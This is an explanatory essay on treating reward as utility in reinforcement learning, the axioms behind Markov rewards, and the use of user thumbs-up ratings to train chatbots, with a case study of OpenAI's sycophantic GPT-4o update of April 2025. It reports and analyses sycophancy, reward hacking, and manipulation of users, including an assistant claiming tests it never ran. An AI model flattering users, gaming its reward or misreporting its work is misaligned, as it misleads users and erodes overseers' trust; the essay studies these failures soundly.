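# Reward as utility in reinforcement learning, and user feedback as the reward for deployed language models

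## Utility, reward and user feedback

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries out actions, receives a number called the reward for each, and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. The companies behind chatbots and coding assistants use this method in the last stages of training. Some of them now base part of the reward on feedback from their own customers, such as a thumbs-up under an answer, a vote between two answers, or a programmer's decision to keep a suggested line of code. The reward has to represent how good the answer was. In that role it resembles utility, the number decision theory uses to represent how much a person wants an outcome. The two ideas developed separately, and whether a click can serve as either depends on why the user clicked.

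### Utility

Decision theory derives numerical utilities from preferences. Suppose someone has ranked three flats to rent, and can either have the middle one for certain or take a gamble that gives her the best flat with some probability and the worst one otherwise. She will take the gamble if it is nearly sure to pay off and refuse it if it is nearly sure to fail, so at some probability in between she is indifferent. If that probability is 70%, the middle flat has a utility of 0.7 on a scale where the worst flat has 0 and the best has 1, because the gamble's expected utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. If she were indifferent at 20% instead, the middle flat's utility would be only 0.2, much closer to the worst flat's, even though her ranking would be the same.

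Utility in this sense is a number assigned to each outcome so that a person's preferences between gambles match the expected values of those numbers. Such numbers exist only if the person's preferences are consistent in certain ways. *Decision Theory* (Steele and Stefánsson 2020), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the method to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, and notes two limits. First, the zero and the unit are arbitrary, so the worst flat could be 1 and the best 5, which would make the middle one 3.8. Second, the numbers can't be compared between people. Two tenants could give identical answers about every gamble even if the flats range from misery to delight for one and from bad to slightly less bad for the other.

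Economists and philosophers also often disagree about what a preference is. Many economists identify it with choice, so whatever a person picks is by definition what she prefers. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, take it to be a judgement that one thing is better than another, which explains the choice but can differ from it. The dispute matters for user feedback because a click is a choice, and on the philosophers' view it may not match what the user prefers.

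### Reward and return

In reinforcement learning, a system learns its behaviour from rewards that are defined beforehand. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. At each step, the thermostat reads the temperature and switches the heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that turns a temperature reading into an action. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Through repeated trial and error, training shifts the policy towards actions that brought more reward, until the heater goes on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

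Training aims to maximize the return, the sum of rewards over the whole interaction, in which later rewards may count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, three consecutive rewards of 1 give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If anything in reinforcement learning corresponds to utility, it is the return, because it scores a whole course of events, while a reward scores only one step.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, proposed the reward hypothesis, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) quotes and examines. It holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the total reward a system can expect to receive, where each reward is a single number. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contests the hypothesis, listing it among three assumptions that the field should relax. Bowling and colleagues also distinguish the learning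 system's own goals from the goals a designer has for it. Training a chatbot on user feedback adds a third party, because the company has the goal but the user supplies the signal from which the model learns.

### How a language model gets a reward

No instrument measures the quality of a paragraph, so the usual substitute is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers supply the reward. The standard method has three stages. Engineers first train a language model to imitate good example answers. They then pay annotators, who follow written guidelines, to compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and fit a second model to those comparisons. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to write answers that the second model scores highly. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI system on which ChatGPT's training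 was modelled, used about 10,000 example answers, 33,000 prompts for the comparisons and 31,000 prompts for the final stage.

The feedback consists of comparisons because people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write the ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example from a public dataset. When asked about the president of South Africa, one model replied "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that its information might be out of date. The rater preferred the second reply.

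The model that turns such verdicts into scores is the reward model. It predicts human judgements, and its prediction then serves as the reward. The link between scores and verdicts is usually a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score rA and answer B has score rB, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88% and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, because the predictions depend only on the gaps between scores.

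The fitted reward is an estimated utility. Liu and colleagues describe the step as fitting a latent utility, a hidden quantity inferred only from noisy choices. It differs somewhat from the utility in the flats example, where the distance between two outcomes came from the risk a person would run. Here the distance comes from how reliably people pick one answer over the other. If 95% of annotators prefer the version without a typo, the gap is about 3, even if none of them cares much. The reward model also merges comparisons from many people into one scale, although separate people's utilities provide no basis for doing so.

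The last stage needs a brake. A reward model is an estimate, most trustworthy for answers like those the annotators saw, and a policy that trains against it without limit can drift into text that scores well for bad reasons. So engineers subtract a KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler, who devised the measure), a charge for moving away from the model's starting behaviour. The policy then maximises

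expected reward − β × KL(policy, starting model),

where KL is the average, over the answers that the policy now writes, of the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. An answer ten times as likely as at the start costs 2.3β. The engineers choose β, and a small β is a weak brake.

The same formula shows how training can magnify a slight preference. In the derivation Lambert gives, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and raters prefer one of them 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. With β at 0.1, the fully trained policy gives the favoured answer 88% of the time, about seven times as often as the other.

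The standard recipe also differs from the thermostat example in that each prompt and answer form a complete episode. The whole answer gets a single reward, with no discounting, so the return is just that reward. If a user likes some advice today but loses his savings in March because of it, the return doesn't include the loss.

### What users supply

User feedback is any signal from the people who use a deployed system. Some of it is deliberate, such as a thumbs up or down, a heart reaction, or a vote between two answers shown side by side. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures and, Lambert reports, use the customer's pick in training. Other signals are by-products of use, such as when a user asks for a new answer, repeats the question, closes the tab, writes an angry reply, or keeps or deletes code the assistant wrote.

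Unlike annotators' comparisons, most of these signals are unpaired. A thumbs-up rates one answer to one prompt without showing whether another answer would have been better, and an easy question may collect thumbs-ups whatever the model writes. The Bradley-Terry formula needs two answers to the same prompt, so a company with only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings must either train a model to predict them or use an algorithm designed for single good-or-bad labels. Feedback is also sparse and self-selected, because users can ignore the buttons and those who press them may differ from those who don't. Finally, annotators have guidelines for what to prioritize when accuracy and tone conflict, but users have none, so a thumbs-up may mean that the answer was correct, quick, kind, or on the user's side.

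User feedback is also cheaper than paid annotation. Lambert puts a smaller contract for annotators' comparisons at about $500,000. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that user feedback costs the company nothing and keeps arriving, so training could in principle continue without a break. It adds that satisfied users come back, which is good for business, and that individual feedback could let a model adapt to each person.

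A better argument for user feedback is that annotators are stand-ins too. They judge answers to questions they may not care about, in a controlled setting, and Lambert lists known biases in their judgments, including preferences for length, certain formatting and agreement. The user knows what she wanted and often finds out whether the answer worked, but she is never a neutral judge of a reply to her own message. Lambert mentions an open question, prompted by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the annotator who writes a prompt should also rate the answers to it. Separating the two jobs might reduce flattery, but this is impossible with user feedback because the user does both.

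Companies sometimes train on the user feedback they collect, and they also use it in A/B tests, which give users one of two or more versions at random and compare how the users behave. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes running such tests before a release, measuring thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A/B testing shapes a model less strongly than training does, but it still selects for whatever the measures pick up.

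### From the user's good to the training number

A user asks a chatbot to review an application letter that is due in the morning. The letter is fluent but never mentions the job. She would benefit from learning this while she can still fix it, but at that moment she may prefer to hear that the letter is ready. Her feedback could be a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a thank-you or nothing at all. To produce the number used in training, the company filters this feedback, perhaps fits a model to it, and weights it against other things.

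People who discuss "human preferences" in machine learning often don't distinguish between these four, and this is often harmless. If code fails to run, the failure is bad for the user, who dislikes it and presses thumbs-down, and the reward falls. OpenAI makes the same point when it defends the signal, saying that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Williams and colleagues give four reasons why user feedback can be unreliable as a reward. Users like answers that support what they already think, and they rate an answer now although its harm may come later. In both cases, the feedback can accurately report what users prefer, but the preference is a bad guide to what is good for them. Users also have limited knowledge. When an assistant does part of its work out of sight, they rate what they believe it did, so they may approve of something they would reject if they saw it. Finally,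 some users rate dishonestly to push the model towards harmful behaviour, so the company learns little from their ratings about what makes a good answer. Anyone who defines preference as choice will have difficulty even describing the last two cases, because on that definition a click cannot misreport a preference.

The company decides how user feedback is converted into a training reward. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, and their relative weights shape the resulting model. An update in April 2025 added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a signal, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter people. A change of weight can turn these ratings from a minor correction into a major influence, even if what users mean by them stays the same.

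### Proxies, reward hacking and sycophancy

A proxy is a measurable signal that people use in place of the thing they care about. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a proxy for satisfaction, which is itself a proxy for having been helped. The standard warning about proxies is the popular form of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Lambert writes that training against a proxy typically improves the true objective at first and then makes it worse, while the proxy score keeps rising.

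Reward hacking means raising the reward in a way that the designers did not intend and would not want. For example, a thermostat rewarded for its thermometer's reading could collect full reward in a freezing room if it could warm the thermometer directly. Language models have raised their reward by writing long, very confident answers and, more rarely, by repeating unusual words that a reward model happened to score highly. None of this requires ill will. Williams and colleagues attribute the problem to optimisation itself, which favours any behaviour that influences the source of the reward. When that source is a person, such behaviour can include influencing her mood and beliefs.

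Some reward hacking exploits errors in the reward model. Researchers at Anthropic measured these errors in 2022 by splitting a set of human comparisons in half and fitting a separate reward model to each half. They then trained a policy against one model and scored it with the other. Lambert reports that after roughly 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. More data and better models can reduce these errors.

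Sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests, is harder to remove. If raters prefer flattery to candour, a reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly would still score flattery higher. The KL penalty would slow the language model's drift towards sycophancy, but it penalises movement away from the starting model in any direction, so it would also slow useful changes.

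## When a person's preferences can be written as a reward

A reward scores one step at a time, but people also have preferences about whole conversations. For example, a joke may be welcome once and tiresome the third time. Bowling and colleagues proved exactly which preferences step-by-step scores can represent. Their Markov reward theorem uses five axioms, which are conditions on a person's preferences. A Markov reward (one that depends only on the latest step) can rank everything as she does if and only if her preferences satisfy all five. The current version of the paper comes with a formalisation in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check a proof.

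The axioms concern histories and gambles between them. A history is a finite sequence of steps, each pairing what the system observes with what it does. For a chatbot, a step is a user's message and the reply.

### Four axioms for a utility

Four of the axioms come from von Neumann and Morgenstern. Suppose a user asks an assistant to plan a journey, and the assistant could propose a night bus, a train or a flight.

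Completeness requires a person to have a view on every pair of options. Between the bus and the train, for example, she must either prefer one or find them equally good.

Transitivity requires that if she likes the bus at least as much as the train, and the train at least as much as the flight, she also likes the bus at least as much as the flight. This rules out circular preferences, which no set of numbers could represent because each option's number would have to be larger than itself.

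Independence concerns gambles that share an outcome. If she prefers the bus to the train, she must also prefer a coin toss between the bus and the flight to the same toss between the train and the flight, however the coin is weighted. The two gambles are equally likely to give her the flight, and they differ only in whether she otherwise gets the bus or the train.

Continuity requires that if she ranks the bus best, the train second and the flight worst, there is a break-even point where a gamble between the bus and the flight is exactly as good to her as the train. The utility of the middle flat came from a break-even point of this kind. A person violates this axiom if they would accept no risk of the flight, however small, in exchange for a better chance of the bus.

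Together, these axioms guarantee a utility u for every history, but they attach it to the conversation as a whole. Dividing it among the turns is easy if the reward may have a memory. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step t after a history h as the utility that the step adds:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

These rewards always sum to the right total, but each depends on everything before it, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. For this reason, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, doubt that it is reasonable to learn such rewards.

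### A fifth axiom for a reward

The remaining axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes the need for memory. Write t·h for the history that begins with step t and continues with h, and let γ(t) be a discount factor between 0 and 1, which may differ from step to step. The axiom requires that putting t in front of two histories A and B multiplies the difference between them by γ(t), whatever A and B are:

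u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)).

An axiom about preferences can't mention utilities, so Bowling and colleagues state theirs as indifference between two gambles. One gives t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and B otherwise. The other gives t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and A otherwise.

When γ(t) is 1, both gambles are coin tosses. Suppose t is a tedious identity check, A is a useful conversation and B is a useless one. The first gamble gives a user either the check followed by the useful conversation, or the useless conversation alone. The second gives her either the check followed by the useless conversation, or the useful conversation alone. Both give her a 50% chance of the check and a 50% chance of the useful conversation, so the axiom requires her to be indifferent between them. Her preferences violate the axiom if the check bothers her more before a useful conversation than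 before a useless one.

The reward follows in two lines. Set the utility of an empty history to 0 and let r(t) be the utility of step t alone. Putting the empty history in place of B gives

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Applying this formula repeatedly to a three-step history gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃), which is the discounted return. So when all five axioms hold, the utility of a conversation is its return. Conversely, any preferences whose utility is a return of this form satisfy the axioms.

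The reward is unique up to a positive factor. Doubling every reward changes no preference, but adding a constant to every reward can, because a positive constant raises the total for a long conversation more than for a short one. Bradley-Terry scores can rank single answers, but their zero point is arbitrary, so their sum over a conversation has no definite meaning.

### Flattery that is welcome once

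A user might enjoy one flattering reply but find a second cloying. The table compares her utilities with those the recursion produces.

| Conversation | Her utility | Utility from the recursion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful | 1 | 1 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Helpful, helpful | 2 | 2 |
| One of each, in either order | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Flattering, flattering | 0 | 1 |

The one-turn conversations fix the reward at 1 for a helpful turn and 0.5 for a flattering one. Two helpful turns are worth 2, so 1 + γ(helpful) × 1 = 2 and the discount after a helpful turn is 1. Flattery followed by help is worth 1.5, so 0.5 + γ(flattering) × 1 = 1.5 and the discount after a flattering turn is also 1. With the rewards and discounts all fixed, two flattering turns must be worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, but she values them at 0.

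Her utilities satisfy the first four axioms, so her preferences must violate temporal indifference. With a discount of 1, that axiom requires her to be indifferent between two gambles. The first gives an even chance of "flattery, then help" or "flattery", and the second gives an even chance of "flattery, then flattery" or "help". She prefers the first, which has an expected utility of 1, compared with 0.5 for the second.

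A reward that can depend on earlier turns fits this case. The first flattering turn gets a reward of 0.5, and the second gets 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Because the same reply to the same message gets opposite rewards depending on what preceded it, no reward defined on single turns can fit this case.

If every conversation had exactly two turns, a reward of 1.5 for help and 0 for flattery would match her utilities, provided that the second turn's reward was multiplied by 1/3 after help and by 1 after flattery. That reward no longer matches her utilities if she can leave after one turn, because it gives a single flattering reply the same value as no reply.

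When a goal depends on history, a standard remedy is to include that history in the current step, as *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) suggests. Chatbots already do some of this, since the prompt normally contains the conversation's earlier turns. A reward model that takes the whole prompt as input can score the second flattering reply at −0.5, but it has no information about flattery in a separate chat last week.

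### The agent's goals and the designer's goals

So far, the reward has expressed the preferences of the system that maximises it. Bowling and colleagues call such goals subjective, and the system must then be able to compute the reward from its own observations. They call goals objective when they belong to a designer who watches from outside and gives the system a reward at each step. "Objective" here means only that the goals are external to the system, so they can still be foolish.

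The theorem also applies to designers, with the designer's observations in place of the system's. This helps because a designer may see more than the system does. For example, a coding assistant sees the code it wrote, but its designer may also see that the program crashed that night and can base a reward on the crash. A designer who counts flattering turns can treat "flattering, for the second time" as a different observation from "flattering, for the first time", so the preference in the failing example can be written as a reward.

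A company that trains on user feedback is in the designer's position, but it knows less about the results than the user does. For example, a user who gets help with a job application letter learns whether it got her an interview, while the company usually sees only what she typed and clicked.

### What other results add

If a goal is just one desired behaviour, a Markov reward for it is easy to write. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give a reward of +1 whenever the system takes the desired action and −1 otherwise. Writing a reward becomes difficult when the goal also ranks the imperfect behaviours. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, argue that the whole ranking matters in practice. Training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so a reward that is correct only about which policy is best can still lead training to a bad one.

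*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) describes a walker who travels forever along a cliff on a high, middle or low path and can jump down a level but never climb back. The designer values the high path at 50, the middle path at 0 and the low path at 100. With a fixed discount factor of 0.9, the rewards that give the right value to the best course of action put the high path at −30 and the middle path at −20, which reverses their order. Pitis shows that no other fixed discount below 1 avoids the reversal, but a discount that varies with the situation does. Pitis then starts from seven axioms for rational planning and derives a recursion of the same form as Bowling and colleagues'. The discount factor in this recursion can even exceed 1 in places, provided that rewards are still discounted in the long run. Pitis assumes that preferences don't depend on time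 or history.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive a similar recursion with one extra axiom, memorylessness, under which a future that is better than another stays better whatever came before. The flattery example violates this axiom too. One flattering reply is better than no reply, but after a first flattering reply, a second is worse than stopping. Memorylessness permits a multiplier on future rewards, so an undiscounted sum needs a stronger axiom, additivity. Bowling and colleagues show that temporal indifference covers both cases, with additivity corresponding to a discount of 1.

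Abel and colleagues asked which tasks a reward can express. Alice has a task in mind, and Bob is a learning system that responds only to reward. Alice may specify a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of sequences of events, and for each kind there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where Bob knows only his position. In another, there are two situations and two actions, and Bob must use each action in exactly one situation. If both ways of doing this are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both situations, so using the same action in both is also optimal, even though the task forbids it.

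These failures also occur in randomly chosen tasks. Abel and colleagues varied the settings of several small environments, most with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. Their algorithm efficiently finds a suitable reward when one exists and reports when none does. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

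Some ways of stating a goal can express more than a single Markov reward can. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards used together can pick out any set of deterministic policies. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective and finds none that is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. It also points out that many methods for learning a reward from people assume a Markov reward without checking whether the task has one.

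### Objections to the axioms

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* objects to completeness, drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang to argue that some values, such as happiness and justice, may have no common measure. Bowling and colleagues reply that completeness allows indifference, and point to versions of utility theory that drop the axiom. But being indifferent between two options is different from having no basis for comparing them. If a user is indifferent between a tactful review and a frank one, correcting one typo in the frank review should make her prefer it. If she still can't choose, she wasn't indifferent. A side-by-side vote hides this difference because she has to click something, and a reward model fitted to evenly split votes gives both reviews the same reward.

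Another objection is that people have several objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) quotes Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, whose position it disputes, as saying that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Skalse and Abate prove that when the objectives are Markov rewards, a single Markov reward can represent only weighted combinations of them. It can't give one objective absolute priority, maximise whichever is doing worst, or maximise one while guaranteeing a minimum for another.

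Limits of the last kind are common in business. Suppose a company wants the highest user satisfaction it can get while at most 1% of answers do harm. Policy A scores 5 on satisfaction with 1% harmful answers, and policy B scores 9 with 2%, so the company prefers A. If each policy is mixed half and half with a third policy that refuses every request and scores 0 on both satisfaction and harm, the mixture with A scores 2.5 with 0.5% harm, and the mixture with B scores 4.5 with 1% harm. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the company now prefers the one with B, which violates independence.

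Bowling and colleagues accept that constrained goals can violate independence and continuity, and conclude that the reward hypothesis does not cover such goals. Whether this counts against the hypothesis or against the goals depends on whether rationality requires independence. A cap on harmful answers is an ordinary and sensible policy, so the example gives at least as much reason to doubt the axiom as to doubt the company's goal.

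People's attitudes to risk can violate independence, as in the paradox named after the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The two choices differ only in an 89% chance that both options share, which yields $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Under independence, that difference should not change whether people choose the chance of $5 million.

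A cautious person's preferences can satisfy independence and still not be expressible as a Markov reward. Skalse and Abate describe someone who prefers a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. This preference fits a utility equal to the square root of total earnings, which gives the certain option a value of 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Under this utility, the value of a gain depends on what she already has. Earning 4 is worth 2 if she has nothing, but only 0.76 if she has already earned 5. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can represent such a utility function of total return. The remedy is again to include the past in the present step, here as a running total of earnings.

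Independence also conflicts with a common training method. Engineers often add an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied. The KL penalty is closely related. Independence implies that if two answers are equally good, any random mixture of them is exactly as good, but an entropy bonus scores the mixture higher. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) resolves this by applying independence to randomness in the environment but not to randomness in the policy's own choices.

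The sides disagree less than the title of Skalse and Abate's paper, *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, suggests. Skalse and Abate read the hypothesis as a claim about all goals and give counterexamples, whereas Bowling and colleagues state the conditions under which it holds. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that the theorem settles the hypothesis on its own terms, then discusses another kind of goal.

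The most serious objection for user feedback is that human choices often violate the axioms, as decades of psychological experiments have shown. Bowling and colleagues answer that stating a goal is different from acting on it, and that their theorem concerns goals that someone can state rationally. This defends the theorem but not the use of user feedback as a reward, because feedback such as a click is behaviour rather than a stated goal.

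### What a feedback signal would have to be

The theorem establishes that a suitable reward exists for consistent preferences, but not that a thumbs-up is that reward. As Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, a reward of 7 gets its meaning only from the preferences it represents.

Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers the reward from someone's preferences. For each possible step, it needs the break-even gamble for the step alone and for the same step twice in a row. The discount is then u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. For flattery in the example above, this is 0/0.5 − 1 = −1, which is outside the permitted range and shows the failure. A thumbs-up involves no gamble and no second history, so a company that uses it as the reward has to rely on four conditions instead.

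**A further assumption is that the signal reports the preferences of the person whose good is at stake.** The theorem applies equally to the preferences of a user who wants the truth, a company that wants longer sessions and a prankster who wants the model to be rude. Even an honest user may not be the person whose good is at stake. A user may be delighted with help writing a misleading advertisement that harms the people who read it.

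**Its scale is comparable across prompts and people.** For one person's prompts, this follows from the theorem, which gives her a single reward function with a single unit. If catching a dangerous drug interaction matters to her a hundred times as much as fixing a comma, the reward for catching it must be a hundred times as large, but a thumbs-up counts the same for both. A Bradley-Terry model doesn't solve this, because the gaps between its scores reflect how reliably people choose one response over another, not how much they care.

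Comparing utilities between people requires a further assumption, because each person's utility has its own arbitrary unit. Skalse and Abate compare their result on several objectives to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, under which a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem doesn't specify the weights, so a company that counts every click equally has chosen them, perhaps unintentionally.

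**The reward adds up over turns without memory.** The theorem requires this condition for a Markov reward, because it is temporal indifference with a discount of 1. People who give rewards by hand tend to violate it. Abel and colleagues cite earlier research in which human trainers' rewards depended on the learner's whole policy and not just on its latest action, as when a trainer stops praising something that has become routine. The standard recipe avoids this condition by treating each answer as a complete episode.

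**The model cannot shift the reward by influencing the person.** This is a further assumption, and training itself can reward the model for violating it. The theorem compares policies by one fixed set of preferences, but a deployed policy can affect the user. An assistant can change what she believes, for instance by telling her that it ran tests it never ran. Her preferences stay the same, but her thumbs-up no longer reflects them. An assistant can also change what she wants. After months of praise, for example, she may mark down any reply that doesn't praise her. Her earlier and later preferences then disagree, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing between them.

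A designer who objects to manipulation can include it among the things to be ranked, and if the resulting preferences satisfy the axioms, some reward will penalize manipulation. But someone has to notice the manipulation to apply that penalty, and a fully deceived user can't.

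## ChatGPT: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model was praising almost anything users told it. OpenAI admitted that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company published two accounts of what went wrong, and newspapers later interviewed dozens of its staff, so outsiders know a good deal about how user ratings were used in the reward and why nobody stopped the release.

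### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI had updated GPT-4o several times since its launch in May 2024. For each update, engineers test many small changes to the training separately and then combine them in one model. The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and data freshness. The feedback change added a reward signal computed from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, but it does not describe that signal further. Memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. One plausible reason is that earlier conversations can reveal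 a user's opinions, so the model can agree with them more precisely.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and complaints started at once. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI watched the reaction over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the behaviour. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

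That previous version, from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot annoyingly sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version was one of them. OpenAI kept it because returning to an earlier version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

This makes it harder to blame the thumbs data alone. If that signal was first added to the reward in April, something else had already made the March version flatter people. OpenAI's accounts leave the timing unclear. The second describes the thumbs signal as an addition in the April update, but the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions thumbs ratings among the ways the company generally teaches its models. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that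 users liked, whereas OpenAI wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

### How a change of weight reverses the result

OpenAI did not publish the weights it used or the result of training the same model without the thumbs signal, so the size of the signal's effect is unknown. An example with invented numbers can still show how such a signal works.

Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. The primary signal scores a candid reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the user signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the user signal has weight w and the primary signal has the rest, the total rewards are

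candid: (1 − w) × 1.0 + w × 0.4 = 1 − 0.6w

flattering: (1 − w) × 0.6 + w × 0.9 = 0.6 + 0.3w.

The two are equal when 0.9w = 0.4, so the flattering reply scores higher once w passes 0.44. The last column of the table applies the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with β at 0.1 and both replies equally likely before training.

| Weight of user signal | Candid reply | Flattering reply | How often the trained model flatters |
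| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 10% |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 62% |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 80% |

Between weights of 0.2 and 0.6, the model goes from flattering one user in ten to flattering four in five.

An engineer can cause this without changing the primary signal. If the engineer keeps its weight at 1 and adds the user signal at 0.5, the candid reply still scores higher, by 1.2 to 1.05. A second change that favours flattery just as strongly brings the totals to 1.4 for candour and 1.5 for flattery, so the two changes together reverse the result, though each looked safe alone. The example matches OpenAI's explanation only loosely, since memory and fresher data are not reward signals, but it shows how separate tests could have missed the combined effect.

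The threshold of 0.44 also depends on the scale of the scores. If the user signal's scores were twice as large, the threshold at which flattery wins would drop to 0.29. To judge whether a weight is small, a company has to know how widely each signal's scores vary on the prompts where the signals disagree.

### Why the review let it through

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests of ability and behaviour, safety tests, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, and an A/B test on a small number of users. The April update did well on the automated tests. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the published document on how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. Anthropic, a competitor, had built such a test in 2022.

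The A/B test was also favourable. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and tried these on users. Users preferred the answers from one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Only the hands-on testers had doubts, and accounts differ on how specific their doubts were. OpenAI wrote that some testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but that none explicitly flagged sycophancy during the testing. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, but then poor communication was partly to blame. OpenAI released HH because the users who had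 tried it liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the training had just added a reward based on those ratings. A model that learns to please raters should do well when more raters judge it, whether or not it has become more useful. Testing on new people doesn't help if they also prefer agreement. Choosing the most popular of several versions then selects further for agreement.

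An average can also hide rare harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. That is about 7 people in a test on 10,000. If an update doubled that number, the thumbs-up rate would barely change, and some of those 14 people might be among the most enthusiastic raters.

OpenAI first said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with users who enjoy flattery at first but later tire of it. But HH also did better on daily returns, which measure behaviour over a longer period than a single click, so a longer horizon would not fix the problem if OpenAI measures satisfaction by whether people come back.

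OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company looks at whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". For most people, returning probably does show that. But in a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more, but in either case it is weak evidence that someone is doing well.

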